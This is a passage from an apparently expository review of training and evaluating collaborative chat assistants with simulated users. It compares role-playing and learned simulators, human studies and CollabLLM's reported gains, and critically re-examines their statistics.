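In social conversations, ratings made with hindsight are a good starting point because they need less computation than Shapley values, which take roughly 25 simulated continuations per utterance and have so far shown only a modest advantage. Turn scores combined with a value network look promising when conversations run for ten or more turns and can develop in very different directions. A group average calculated separately for each turn is worth trying first, because it needs less computation and the 9.9-point gap doesn't rule it out. For self-play between different roles, where no such group exists, a value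 network is the better choice.

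## Choosing the user the model practises with

The simulated user is the policy's environment, so the policy learns whatever earns reward with that particular user. If $J(\pi, U)$ is the average reward of a policy $\pi$ in conversations with a user $U$, training looks for

$$\pi_U = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, U)$$

but developers want a high $J(\pi_U, H)$, where $H$ stands for the people who will use the assistant. The two can differ even if the reward itself is perfect.

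In the earlier composting example, asking who the readers were improved the article by 0.2 and carried a penalty of 0.05 for annoying the user. That assumed a user who always gives a useful answer. If a user does so with probability $q$ and the penalty is $c$, the expected net gain from asking is $0.2q - c$. With the simulated user, this is +0.15. If real users answer usefully only 40% of the time and find the question twice as annoying, it is −0.02, and the trained assistant serves them slightly worse than one that drafts immediately.

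Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators, ordinary chat models instructed to act as users, make this problem worse. The simulators write predictable, cooperative messages, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A policy that practises with a predictable user is trained on only a narrow range of conversations.

### Where the user's messages come from

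Role-playing simulators are the usual choice because they need no human data. Suh and colleagues took their simulator's prompt from CollabLLM. Before each message, the simulator has to summarise the assistant's current answer and write down its reasoning about what to say next, but the assistant receives only the message. The prompt also gives the simulated user preferences, such as short answers, and limited knowledge, so that it misses some of the assistant's mistakes.

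One easy way to make such a simulator more realistic is to start each conversation with a message that a real person wrote and let the simulator continue. Another is to vary the persona. Suh and colleagues wrote one persona who is in a hurry and responds to questions with "just guess", one who makes a typing error in about every fifth word, and one who asks things the assistant can't know, such as what a colleague would think. During GRPO training, all conversations in a group get the same persona, because otherwise a good reply to the impatient user could score below a mediocre reply to a patient one.

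A learned simulator is trained on messages that people wrote. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models. The model learns to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far, whereas chat models are usually trained to predict the assistant's reply. It also receives a short summary of what the user wanted, which another language model wrote after reading the whole conversation. Where the real user stopped writing, the simulator learns to output a marker that ends the chat.

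Developers can also train on recorded conversations without a simulator. Every user message is real, but nobody responds to the new replies the policy writes during training.

| Source of the user | First message | Later messages | Responds to new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | Model | Model following instructions | Yes |
| Role-playing with a real opening | Person | Model following instructions | Yes |
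| Role-playing with a real opening and personas | Person | Model following varied instructions | Yes |
| Learned simulator | Person | Model trained on people's messages | Yes |
| Recorded conversations | Person | Person | No |

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant with each of the four simulators in the table and kept everything else constant. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and all four simulators used Qwen2.5-14B. Training used GRPO with groups of five conversations, each lasting up to five exchanges. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small, rated every finished conversation from 0 to 10, and their average was the reward. Each run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight GPUs.

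The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held back from the WildChat release. The assistant writes only the last reply in each. Three language models that were not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The assistant that meets more of them wins.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
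|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing with a real opening and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Learned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The plain role-playing simulator and the learned one differ by 7.9 percentage points in requirements met. Real opening messages account for 3.0 points and personas for another 1.1, which leaves about half the difference between the best role-playing version and the learned simulator. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found the same order, with win rates from 54.9% to 67.0%.

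The learned simulator helped most with creative writing, where it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points compared with plain role-playing. Role-play requests and editing came next. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. Those tasks usually have a right answer, and practising with a more realistic user doesn't make a small model better at finding it.

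A larger simulator helped mainly when it had learned from people. With learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant beat the untrained version in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages better. For role-playing, Suh and colleagues switched to the newer Qwen3 models and got 60.0% with 14 billion parameters and 63.3% with 32 billion. They conclude that scaling brings no significant gain, but their direct comparison suggests a small one. The assistant trained with the 32-billion version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 53.3% of the time, and the confidence interval just excludes 50%. The 32-billion role-playing simulator still gave worse results than the 7-billion learned one.

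### Testing each assistant with the other simulators

Developers usually test an assistant with the same kind of simulator it practised with. To see what this misses, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second learned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with newer GPT models. The scores come from the two judges used in training, rescaled to 0–100.

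| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Role-playing | With real opening | With personas | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With a real opening and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

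The columns show how each assistant was trained. In the top row, all four trained assistants score about the same. With the second learned simulator, which none of them had practised with, their scores range from 73.0 to 82.8. Suh and colleagues also compared two assistants as conversations got longer. With the learned simulator, both assistants' scores fell, but the score of the one trained on role-playing with real openings fell much faster. With a role-playing simulator, the gap between them stayed about the same.

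Cross-testing is much cheaper than a study with people, and it ranked the assistants correctly. It was less reliable for judging whether training had helped at all. When tested with the learned simulator, the assistant trained on plain role-playing scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people preferred neither. This mismatch may be partly because the human study used different tasks, but some of the 12-point gain may also reflect the particular preferences of the two judges used in training.

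### What 283 people preferred

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each was assigned a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, chose a topic from a list, and answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was. They then talked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

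| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned simulator, against role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Three days of training with the plain role-playing simulator therefore did not measurably benefit these users. Participants often found that the resulting assistant was thorough but stiff and used too many bullet points. They described the one trained with the learned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary.

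This study is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to people, but it covers only writing tasks and small assistants, and it left out the stronger role-playing simulators. The role-playing simulator it did test invented its own opening messages, while the learned one started from real ones, so the comparison varied both the simulator and the openings. On WildBench, real openings alone accounted for a good part of the gap.

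WildBench is biased towards the learned simulator because both draw on WildChat. They use different conversations, but the kinds of users and requests are similar. The Prolific participants came from outside that dataset and still preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator, though by a smaller margin.

In the human study's side-by-side format, each turn continued from the preferred reply, so neither assistant controlled a whole conversation. A question that would have helped two turns later was dropped unless the participant immediately preferred it to a finished draft. The results therefore show which replies people liked during a shared conversation, but not which assistant would have produced the better final document. CollabLLM's user study avoided this problem by giving each participant one assistant.

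### Training on recorded conversations

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, using ordinary single-turn training. They cut real WildChat conversations off after each user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and had the same judges score only that reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-playing, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3%.

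In this experiment, single-turn training with real users' messages worked better than multi-turn training with a role-playing user. WildBench favours the single-turn method because it also tests one reply to a fixed history, so it can't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the learned simulator did better by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, a modest gain for the added complexity. Suh and colleagues didn't run a human comparison of these two assistants.

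Recorded conversations also contain feedback that this simple method ignores. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) to use this feedback. They found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tries the same request again and adds some feedback, such as asking for more detail. The share rises to 83% after the fifth turn.

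RLHI has two versions. In the first, user-guided rewrites, the model uses the user's follow-up to revise the reply that prompted it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original, given only the conversation before the follow-up and a summary of the user's preferences. The second, user-based rewards, works for requests without feedback. The model generates 64 replies, and a reward model given the same kind of summary picks the best and worst as a training pair.

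Both versions made Llama-3.1-8B better at following instructions and adapting to individual users, and a human study showed the same trend. The version with user-based rewards also won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single requests, after correcting for length. User-guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. They pointed out a faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it.

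The follow-ups in WildChat respond to replies from ChatGPT. To avoid training on GPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced those replies with ones that Llama wrote from the surrounding context, so a user's complaint may be about a fault that the new reply doesn't have. They discarded revisions that scored below the original, which removed some of these bad pairs. A deployed assistant that learned from users' responses to its own replies would avoid the mismatch.

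RLHI, like Sotopia-RL, uses later turns to improve an earlier reply, and the feedback in WildChat comes from people. But a recorded user can only show how to improve the reply they saw. If the model asks a clarifying question where ChatGPT wrote a draft, the record doesn't contain the user's answer. Training on multi-turn strategies still requires a person or a program to respond to the model.

### How simulated customers differ from real people

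Customer service is a harder test for a simulator than open conversation, because the user has to follow detailed instructions and give the right facts. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the same customers, using GPT-5.2 as the service agent throughout.

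| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, mentioned that it couldn't remember the order number, and later specified the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight.

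Such customers are easier to serve. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that hides how agents cope with vague or impatient customers. However, some of the gap may come from participants' mistakes, since a participant who overlooks a detail in the instructions can make the agent fail the automatic check of the database. The participants were also acting out someone else's problem, and real customers would probably know their own situation better.

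To compare simulators overall, Zhou and colleagues calculate how closely each behavior matches the human rate. If a simulator shows a behavior at rate $M$ and people at rate $H$, the match is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

As a simulated user, GPT-4o scores 48 out of 100 for polite expressions. The full index averages four groups of such behaviors with two other measures. One is how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on easy and hard tasks, and the other is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0 on the full index, compared with 92.7 when one group of people is scored against another.

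All four models fine-tuned to imitate users that Zhou and colleagues tested produced lower success rates than human users did, and none scored above 67.2 on the index. UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat much like Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to trouble following complex instructions rather than to realism. Learning from real users therefore seems to help only if the simulator can also handle the task, and a simulator trained on open conversations may not work well for customer service.

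Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in humans. But uncertainty rose from 7%, which was about right, to 13%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Personas did help a little in Suh and colleagues' experiment, which judged them by how good the resulting assistant was rather than by how closely they resembled people.

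Simulated customers also rate agents more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They judged from the task description and the conversation, so they may have missed real errors in the database. But an agent trained on this check alone will learn little about how customers experience the conversation.

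### Practising with users who leave things out

If simulated users are too easy, one remedy is to hide part of what they say from the agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a cooperative simulated user. Each sentence the user wrote had a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]" before it reached the agent. The simulator still received its original message, so it behaved like someone who thinks they have been clear. This method keeps the user's goals and knowledge the same, whereas prompting the simulator to be vague could change both.

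They trained agents with GRPO on retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, where the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| User in training | τ²-bench, complete messages | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete messages | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
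| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% of sentences masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% of sentences masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent performed worse when messages were masked, and practising with masked messages didn't reliably reduce the drop. On τ²-bench, this practice made the agent worse with complete messages and no better with masked ones. The largest benefit in the table is 2.5 points, while three runs of the same setup differed by as much as 6.1. Mixing different masking rates, or raising the rate gradually during training, didn't clearly help either.

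To find out why, Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning the agent that messages might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked turn, but its success in ToolWOZ barely changed. They next examined 150 places in the conversations where masking seemed to have removed a necessary detail. Restoring the original message there raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat the message recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. The agents mostly needed to recognise which missing details mattered.

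A new training method called STAGPO did help. Before each turn, the agent writes a hidden note about what the task requires, what is missing and how it's trying to find out. Rather than matching turns by turn number alone, the algorithm compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

With masked users in ToolWOZ, the larger agent reached 81.5% with STAGPO and 74.8% with GRPO. It still reached 80.8% with STAGPO when it had practised only with complete messages, so almost all of the improvement over GRPO came from better credit assignment rather than from practising with difficult users. The smaller agent reached 76.8% with STAGPO and masked practice, and 72.9% with STAGPO and complete messages only, so masked practice may have contributed more there.

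These results are consistent with the benefit of realistic users. Masking removes information at random, and an agent can do little about most of the losses except ask again. A realistic user is difficult in more systematic ways, such as changing the requirements or ignoring half of a question, which an agent can learn to anticipate. Real people also don't mark what they leave out, and all the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results provide little evidence about practice with people who naturally leave things out.

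### Simulators trained on more than people's wording

Training a simulated user to imitate real users' messages one at a time doesn't guarantee that it makes realistic decisions. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 8,040 real chats between customers and merchants. Customers left contact details in about half of the real test chats, but a simulator trained only to imitate their messages did so in 12% of conversations. Ordinary chat models varied from 6% to 80%.

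Chen and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning for the simulator itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled every customer message in the real chats with a score for how interested the customer seemed. The simulator learned to output such a score along with each message. It then talked to a fixed assistant and earned reward for ending with the same level of interest as the real customer and for getting there in a similar way:

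$$R_{\text{traj}} = \eta\,\exp\!\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|\hat T - T|}{T}\right]$$

$D$ is the difference between the two series of interest scores after the algorithm stretches them to match as closely as possible, and $\hat T$ and $T$ are the lengths of the simulated and real conversations. If a real customer's interest goes 2, 3, 3, 5 and the simulated customer's goes 2, 3, 5, $D$ is zero and only the difference in length counts. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strict the comparison is, and $\eta$ lowers the reward if the interest hardly changes.

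After this training, 50.5% of simulated customers left their details, close to the real 51.2%. Human annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Simulated and human customers also ranked seven assistants in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.955). This suggests TRACER is useful for comparing existing assistants. Chen and colleagues didn't use it to train an assistant. Training is a more demanding use because the assistant can adapt to the simulator's weaknesses.

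UserLM-2.0 addresses the weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in learned simulators, which is that they lose track of the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat and then trained it with GRPO. The reward for a simulated conversation was

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

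If the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, quality is zero and so is the whole reward. Coverage measures how many parts of the task the simulator has mentioned. The simulator sees only a rough description of the task while the judge has the detailed list, so the simulator can't score well just by rewording its instructions. Termination rewards the simulator for leaving the conversation at the right time.

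A small classifier measures naturalness by estimating whether a person wrote the user's messages. When Gul and colleagues kept this classifier fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output.

In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the task and is classified as real by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Suh and colleagues' simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol with a role-playing prompt. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid. For tasks with seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%.

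Reinforcement learning mainly helped the simulator stay on task. It raised average coverage from 76.0% to 88.0%, but the share of conversations that fooled at least one detector rose only from 68.2% to 71.8%. After reinforcement learning, UserLM-2.0 became easier to recognise for a detector trained on each simulator's own output.

In the same test, Suh and colleagues' simulator mentioned only 60.7% of each task on average, but people still preferred the assistant trained with it. Realistic responses may matter more in training than complete ones, or a simulator that stays on task might produce an even better assistant. Gul and colleagues trained no assistant with UserLM-2.0, so their results don't show whether either explanation is right.

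Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained agents with their new simulator. They built the simulator from human conversations, then added data in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned from these reports to write a private thought before each message. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on a range of simulation tasks, including 13 difficult behaviors found in the same data, such as keeping preferences unstated, adding requirements one by one and refusing to clarify. The simulator earned more reward if the behavior was well timed and seemed natural, and less if it merely described the behavior.

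Phan and colleagues gave two agents the same GRPO training in the environments that Qian and colleagues built for UserRL, with MIMESIS as the user for one agent and GPT-5.5 for the other. They then tested both agents with nine simulators that had not been used to train either one. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54 compared with 26.10. This extends Suh and colleagues' result to tasks such as booking travel and to a comparison with a much stronger role-playing model.

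The private thoughts can also help train the agent. After a conversation, another model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have improved its reply. A copy of the agent then rereads the original reply with this note $n$ in view. Each token $y$ of the reply gets a weight

$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, n) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big)$$

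where $H$ is the conversation up to that token. Tokens that look better in light of the note get more weight, and an extra training term makes them more likely in future. The agent never sees such notes when it is in use. This raised the average score to 31.09, again with an improvement for all nine simulators.

Phan and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 as an agent completes 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users but 82% to 84% with leading chat models as users. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with real users, but with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the better agent rather than easier users, and their own simulators, which they compared with the same figure, look more accurate than they are. The training comparison doesn't depend on this figure, but all nine of its test users were language models,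 and in Suh and colleagues' study, results clearly improved with unfamiliar simulators but not at all with people.

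## Measuring whether an assistant collaborates better

A good collaborator helps the user get a good result without too much work, and leaves the user satisfied. An assistant can achieve some of these goals without the others. One that asks ten questions may write the best article but annoy most people, and users may be pleased with a polished draft delivered immediately because they haven't noticed its mistakes. Researchers therefore measure the result, the user's effort and the user's opinion separately, though each measure can be misleading.

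### The result, the effort and the user's opinion

The result is easiest to measure when a program can check it, for example by running tests on code, but articles have no such check. For CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues use BLEU to compare the finished document with an article published on Medium, so a good article with different wording scores badly. The simulated user sees the Medium article and has instructions not to copy it, but some of the matching phrases may still come from the user rather than the assistant.

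Checklists depend less on wording, and they can show what improved, which a single average would hide. Suh and colleagues sorted many of their checklist items by what each one tests. They found that training with a learned simulator made replies clearer, more specific and more neutral in tone, but didn't significantly improve calculations, code or compliance with length and format limits.

The user's effort is harder to measure. Wu and colleagues count the tokens the assistant writes, which measures how much the user has to read but leaves out thinking and typing. An assistant that replaces a long draft with three difficult questions therefore looks efficient, even though it has moved work to the user. The time a person spends covers all three, but a simulator can't provide it. Simulators may also continue a conversation after a person would have lost patience. Suh and colleagues found that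 role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while their learned simulator stopped at the right point most of the time.

In UserRL, Qian and colleagues measure result and effort together by multiplying each reward by $1/(i+1)$, where $i$ is the turn at which the agent earns it. A reward of 1 counts for 0.33 at turn 2 and 0.1 at turn 9. On this measure, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.652 when training discounted later rewards and 0.453 when it didn't, a much wider gap than on the unweighted score. But discounting and the measure both favour early rewards, so this mostly confirms that the model learned what the training rewarded. UserRL also reports "effective turns", the turn at which a model earns its last reward, and treats a higher number as better. Its best model reached 6.6 and GPT-4o reached 3.4. However, a model that finishes everything by turn 3 would get a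 lower number than one that needs ten turns to do the same.

Another approach is to track how the result improves as the user puts in more effort. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on this research, describes such an experiment from the paper *Completion ≠ Collaboration*. GPT-4o plays a user who is planning a trip and leaves when their patience runs out. It also grades each of the agent's actions on a five-point scale. The experiment measures the user's effort by the number of turns they lead and the tokens they have to process, and compares it with the plan's quality at each turn. Two Claude models made better use of additional effort than several other models. Past a certain point, more effort no longer improved the plan. A clarifying question looks good on this measure only if the plan later improves enough to justify the user's added effort.

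Users can judge things that no metric captures, such as whether a personal statement sounds like them, but they can also miss errors. In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged most of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. Ratings from simulated users are cheaper to collect, and *SimulatorArena* tests whether they can replace human ratings, using 909 annotated conversations between people and language models about maths tutoring and document creation. Simulators that had a profile of the user's background and writing style gave ratings that agreed closely with human judgments. They are therefore useful for comparing assistants on those two tasks, though an assistant trained to get high ratings from a particular simulator would be a harder test of that agreement.

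### CollabLLM's results with a simulated user

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, as in training. They compared it with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with that base model given a long prompt to ask clarifying questions, offer guidance and keep things short. The table shows two of the four trained versions. The last column compares online DPO, the version behind the paper's headline figures, with the prompted model.

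| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | PPO | Online DPO | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 | +5.1% |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% | +18.2% |
| Maths, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% | +32.0% |
| Documents, tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 | −8.3% |
| Code, tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,350 | 1,310 | −13.2% |
| Maths, tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,590 | 2,370 | −18.3% |
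| Documents, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 | +48.4% |
| Code, interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 | +54.3% |
| Maths, interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | +30.4% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, which is the mean of the first three relative changes. In absolute terms, the gains are 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points in code and 4 in maths. The relative gains in code and maths look large because the starting scores were low. Even after training, the assistant failed 87% of the coding tasks and more than 83% of the maths problems. With PPO, the same average would be 13.8%.

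The gains are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues drew 200 maths problems and 600 coding problems. If they tested every model on all of them, the trained assistant solved 33 maths problems and the prompted one 25. Treating the two sets of conversations as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to +11 percentage points in maths and −2 to +6 in code. Comparing the models problem by problem might narrow these intervals. All four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, which is reassuring, although the versions share training data and are compared with the same baseline.

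Prompting alone accounts for about 60% of the total gain over the untrained model on documents, nearly half on code and a quarter on maths. The paper's appendix also includes a system prompt with instructions to ask clarifying questions, but doesn't specify which models received it. If the trained versions did, comparing them with the untrained model would mix the effects of prompting and training. Either way, the prompted model is the fairer baseline.

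Interactivity rose far more than any other measure, but it is the least convincing one, because the LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewards questions much as the interactivity term in the training reward does. On documents, online DPO doubled the untrained model's interactivity score while raising BLEU by only 14%. This shows the model learned the behavior the judge rewards, but users may not want that much of it. The reported average gain of 46.3% is also slightly too high, because its maths figure uses the untrained model as the baseline. Using the prompted model as the baseline throughout gives 44.4%.

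Task success and length are also part of the training reward. This matters less for code and maths, where the user wants a correct program or answer however the model was trained.

### Asking more often and knowing when to ask

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one task would ask clarifying questions on another. They gave the online DPO version, which was trained on coding, questions about short stories from Abg-CoQA, some of which are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home, and the question is where "they" went when they left. This could refer to the whole group leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child.

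| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

The last column shows how often the model answered instead of asking, whether or not the answer was right. CollabLLM therefore asked for clarification more than three times as often when it was needed, but it also did so for 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%.

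A model could get this pattern just by asking more about everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the willingness to ask from the ability to tell the two cases apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of ambiguous questions the model asks about, $F$ is the share of clear questions it asks about, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that asks equally often in both cases has a $d'$ of zero. The untrained model scores 0.32, CollabLLM 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.69. So training made the small model better at recognising ambiguity, not just more inclined to ask. It became about as good at this as GPT-4o, which asks much less often.

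Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common ambiguity is. Suppose a useful question gains the user $b$, a needless one costs $c$, and a share $p$ of questions is ambiguous. CollabLLM does better than the untrained model if

$$0.366\,p\,b > 0.181\,(1-p)\,c$$

In the composting example, a useful question had a net gain of 0.15 and a needless one would lose 0.05, so CollabLLM comes out ahead once about 14% of questions are ambiguous. If a needless question loses as much as a useful one gains, the threshold is 33%. Wu and colleagues report the plain average of the two percentages in the table, on which CollabLLM leads GPT-4o by 62.6% to 55.5%. That average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, so if most questions are clear, it favours a model that asks a lot. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on macro F1, which they also report, with 56.6% to 55.1%.

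Nobody answers the model's question in this test, so it can't show whether asking led to a better answer.

### What 201 people thought of the assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each was randomly assigned to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and chose a topic from a list. Participants wrote short answers to at least six questions about the topic, such as who the main character was. They then worked with one unnamed assistant for at least eight exchanges, aiming for a document of 200 to 500 words. The assistant was the original Llama model, the prompted one or CollabLLM.

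Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. At the end they rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale, and the researchers recorded how long everything took.

| Measure | Untrained | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document "good" | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document "very good" (9 to 10) | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

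CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50. The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This seems to refer to the share of people who gave their document top marks, which rose by 17.6 percentage points, from 39.3% to 56.9%, rather than to the average rating.

The preprint gives no significance tests for these ratings, but a rough check is possible because the percentages fit groups of 61 people for the untrained model and 58 for CollabLLM. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 35 percentage points for top marks and about 4 to 39 for high engagement. This is reasonable evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging, and weaker evidence that they thought it produced better documents.

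People who used CollabLLM also spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model and 15.6% less than those who used the prompted one. The average session lasted 28.4 minutes including breaks, so the saving over the untrained model was roughly three minutes. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so much of this saving probably came from faster exchanges rather than fewer.

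The prompted model is a useful comparison because it also asks questions. Its users took about 6% longer than users of the untrained model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Ratings of both questioning assistants rose during the conversation, but CollabLLM's were consistently higher, so asking more questions doesn't by itself explain its better results. CollabLLM apparently asked better questions. One participant credited it with "making you think of things you never thought of", though another said it had asked for information they had already given.

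Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a worse experience in longer conversations. The eight-exchange minimum may also have contributed, because someone who was satisfied with the article after four exchanges still had to think of four more requests.

Other instructions also favoured assistants that ask questions. Participants already had notes on their topic, but the researchers told them to share these gradually rather than paste them all at once, and to make an effort to answer the assistant's questions. Real users with notes would often paste them immediately, making many of the questions unnecessary. Participants also had to ignore the work of merging pieces of text when they rated the assistant. This could have helped CollabLLM, which one participant praised for focusing on one part of the story at a time.

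*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that Wu and colleagues found real users wrote shorter, more fragmented sentences than the simulated user, paid less attention to grammar, showed more emotion and often changed direction unexpectedly. CollabLLM's gains therefore persisted despite considerable differences in user behavior.

Participants in the CollabLLM user study rated their own documents, and no independent readers compared the finished texts. The study covered only writing, so the coding and maths results were not tested with human users. It also left out an assistant trained in the same way with a single-turn reward, so it can show that people liked CollabLLM better than the model it started from, but not that looking ahead was the reason.

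### Why a later study found no benefit from similar training

Suh and colleagues followed the same general protocol a year later, with the same three kinds of document and similar notes beforehand. As the previous section describes, people had no preference between the untrained assistant and one trained with a role-playing simulator, but they preferred one trained with a learned simulator. The first result appears to contradict the CollabLLM study, which also used a role-playing simulator in training, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

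| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-playing user | GPT-4o-mini, with the detailed task and often the solution | Qwen2.5-14B, with a short summary of the user's aim |
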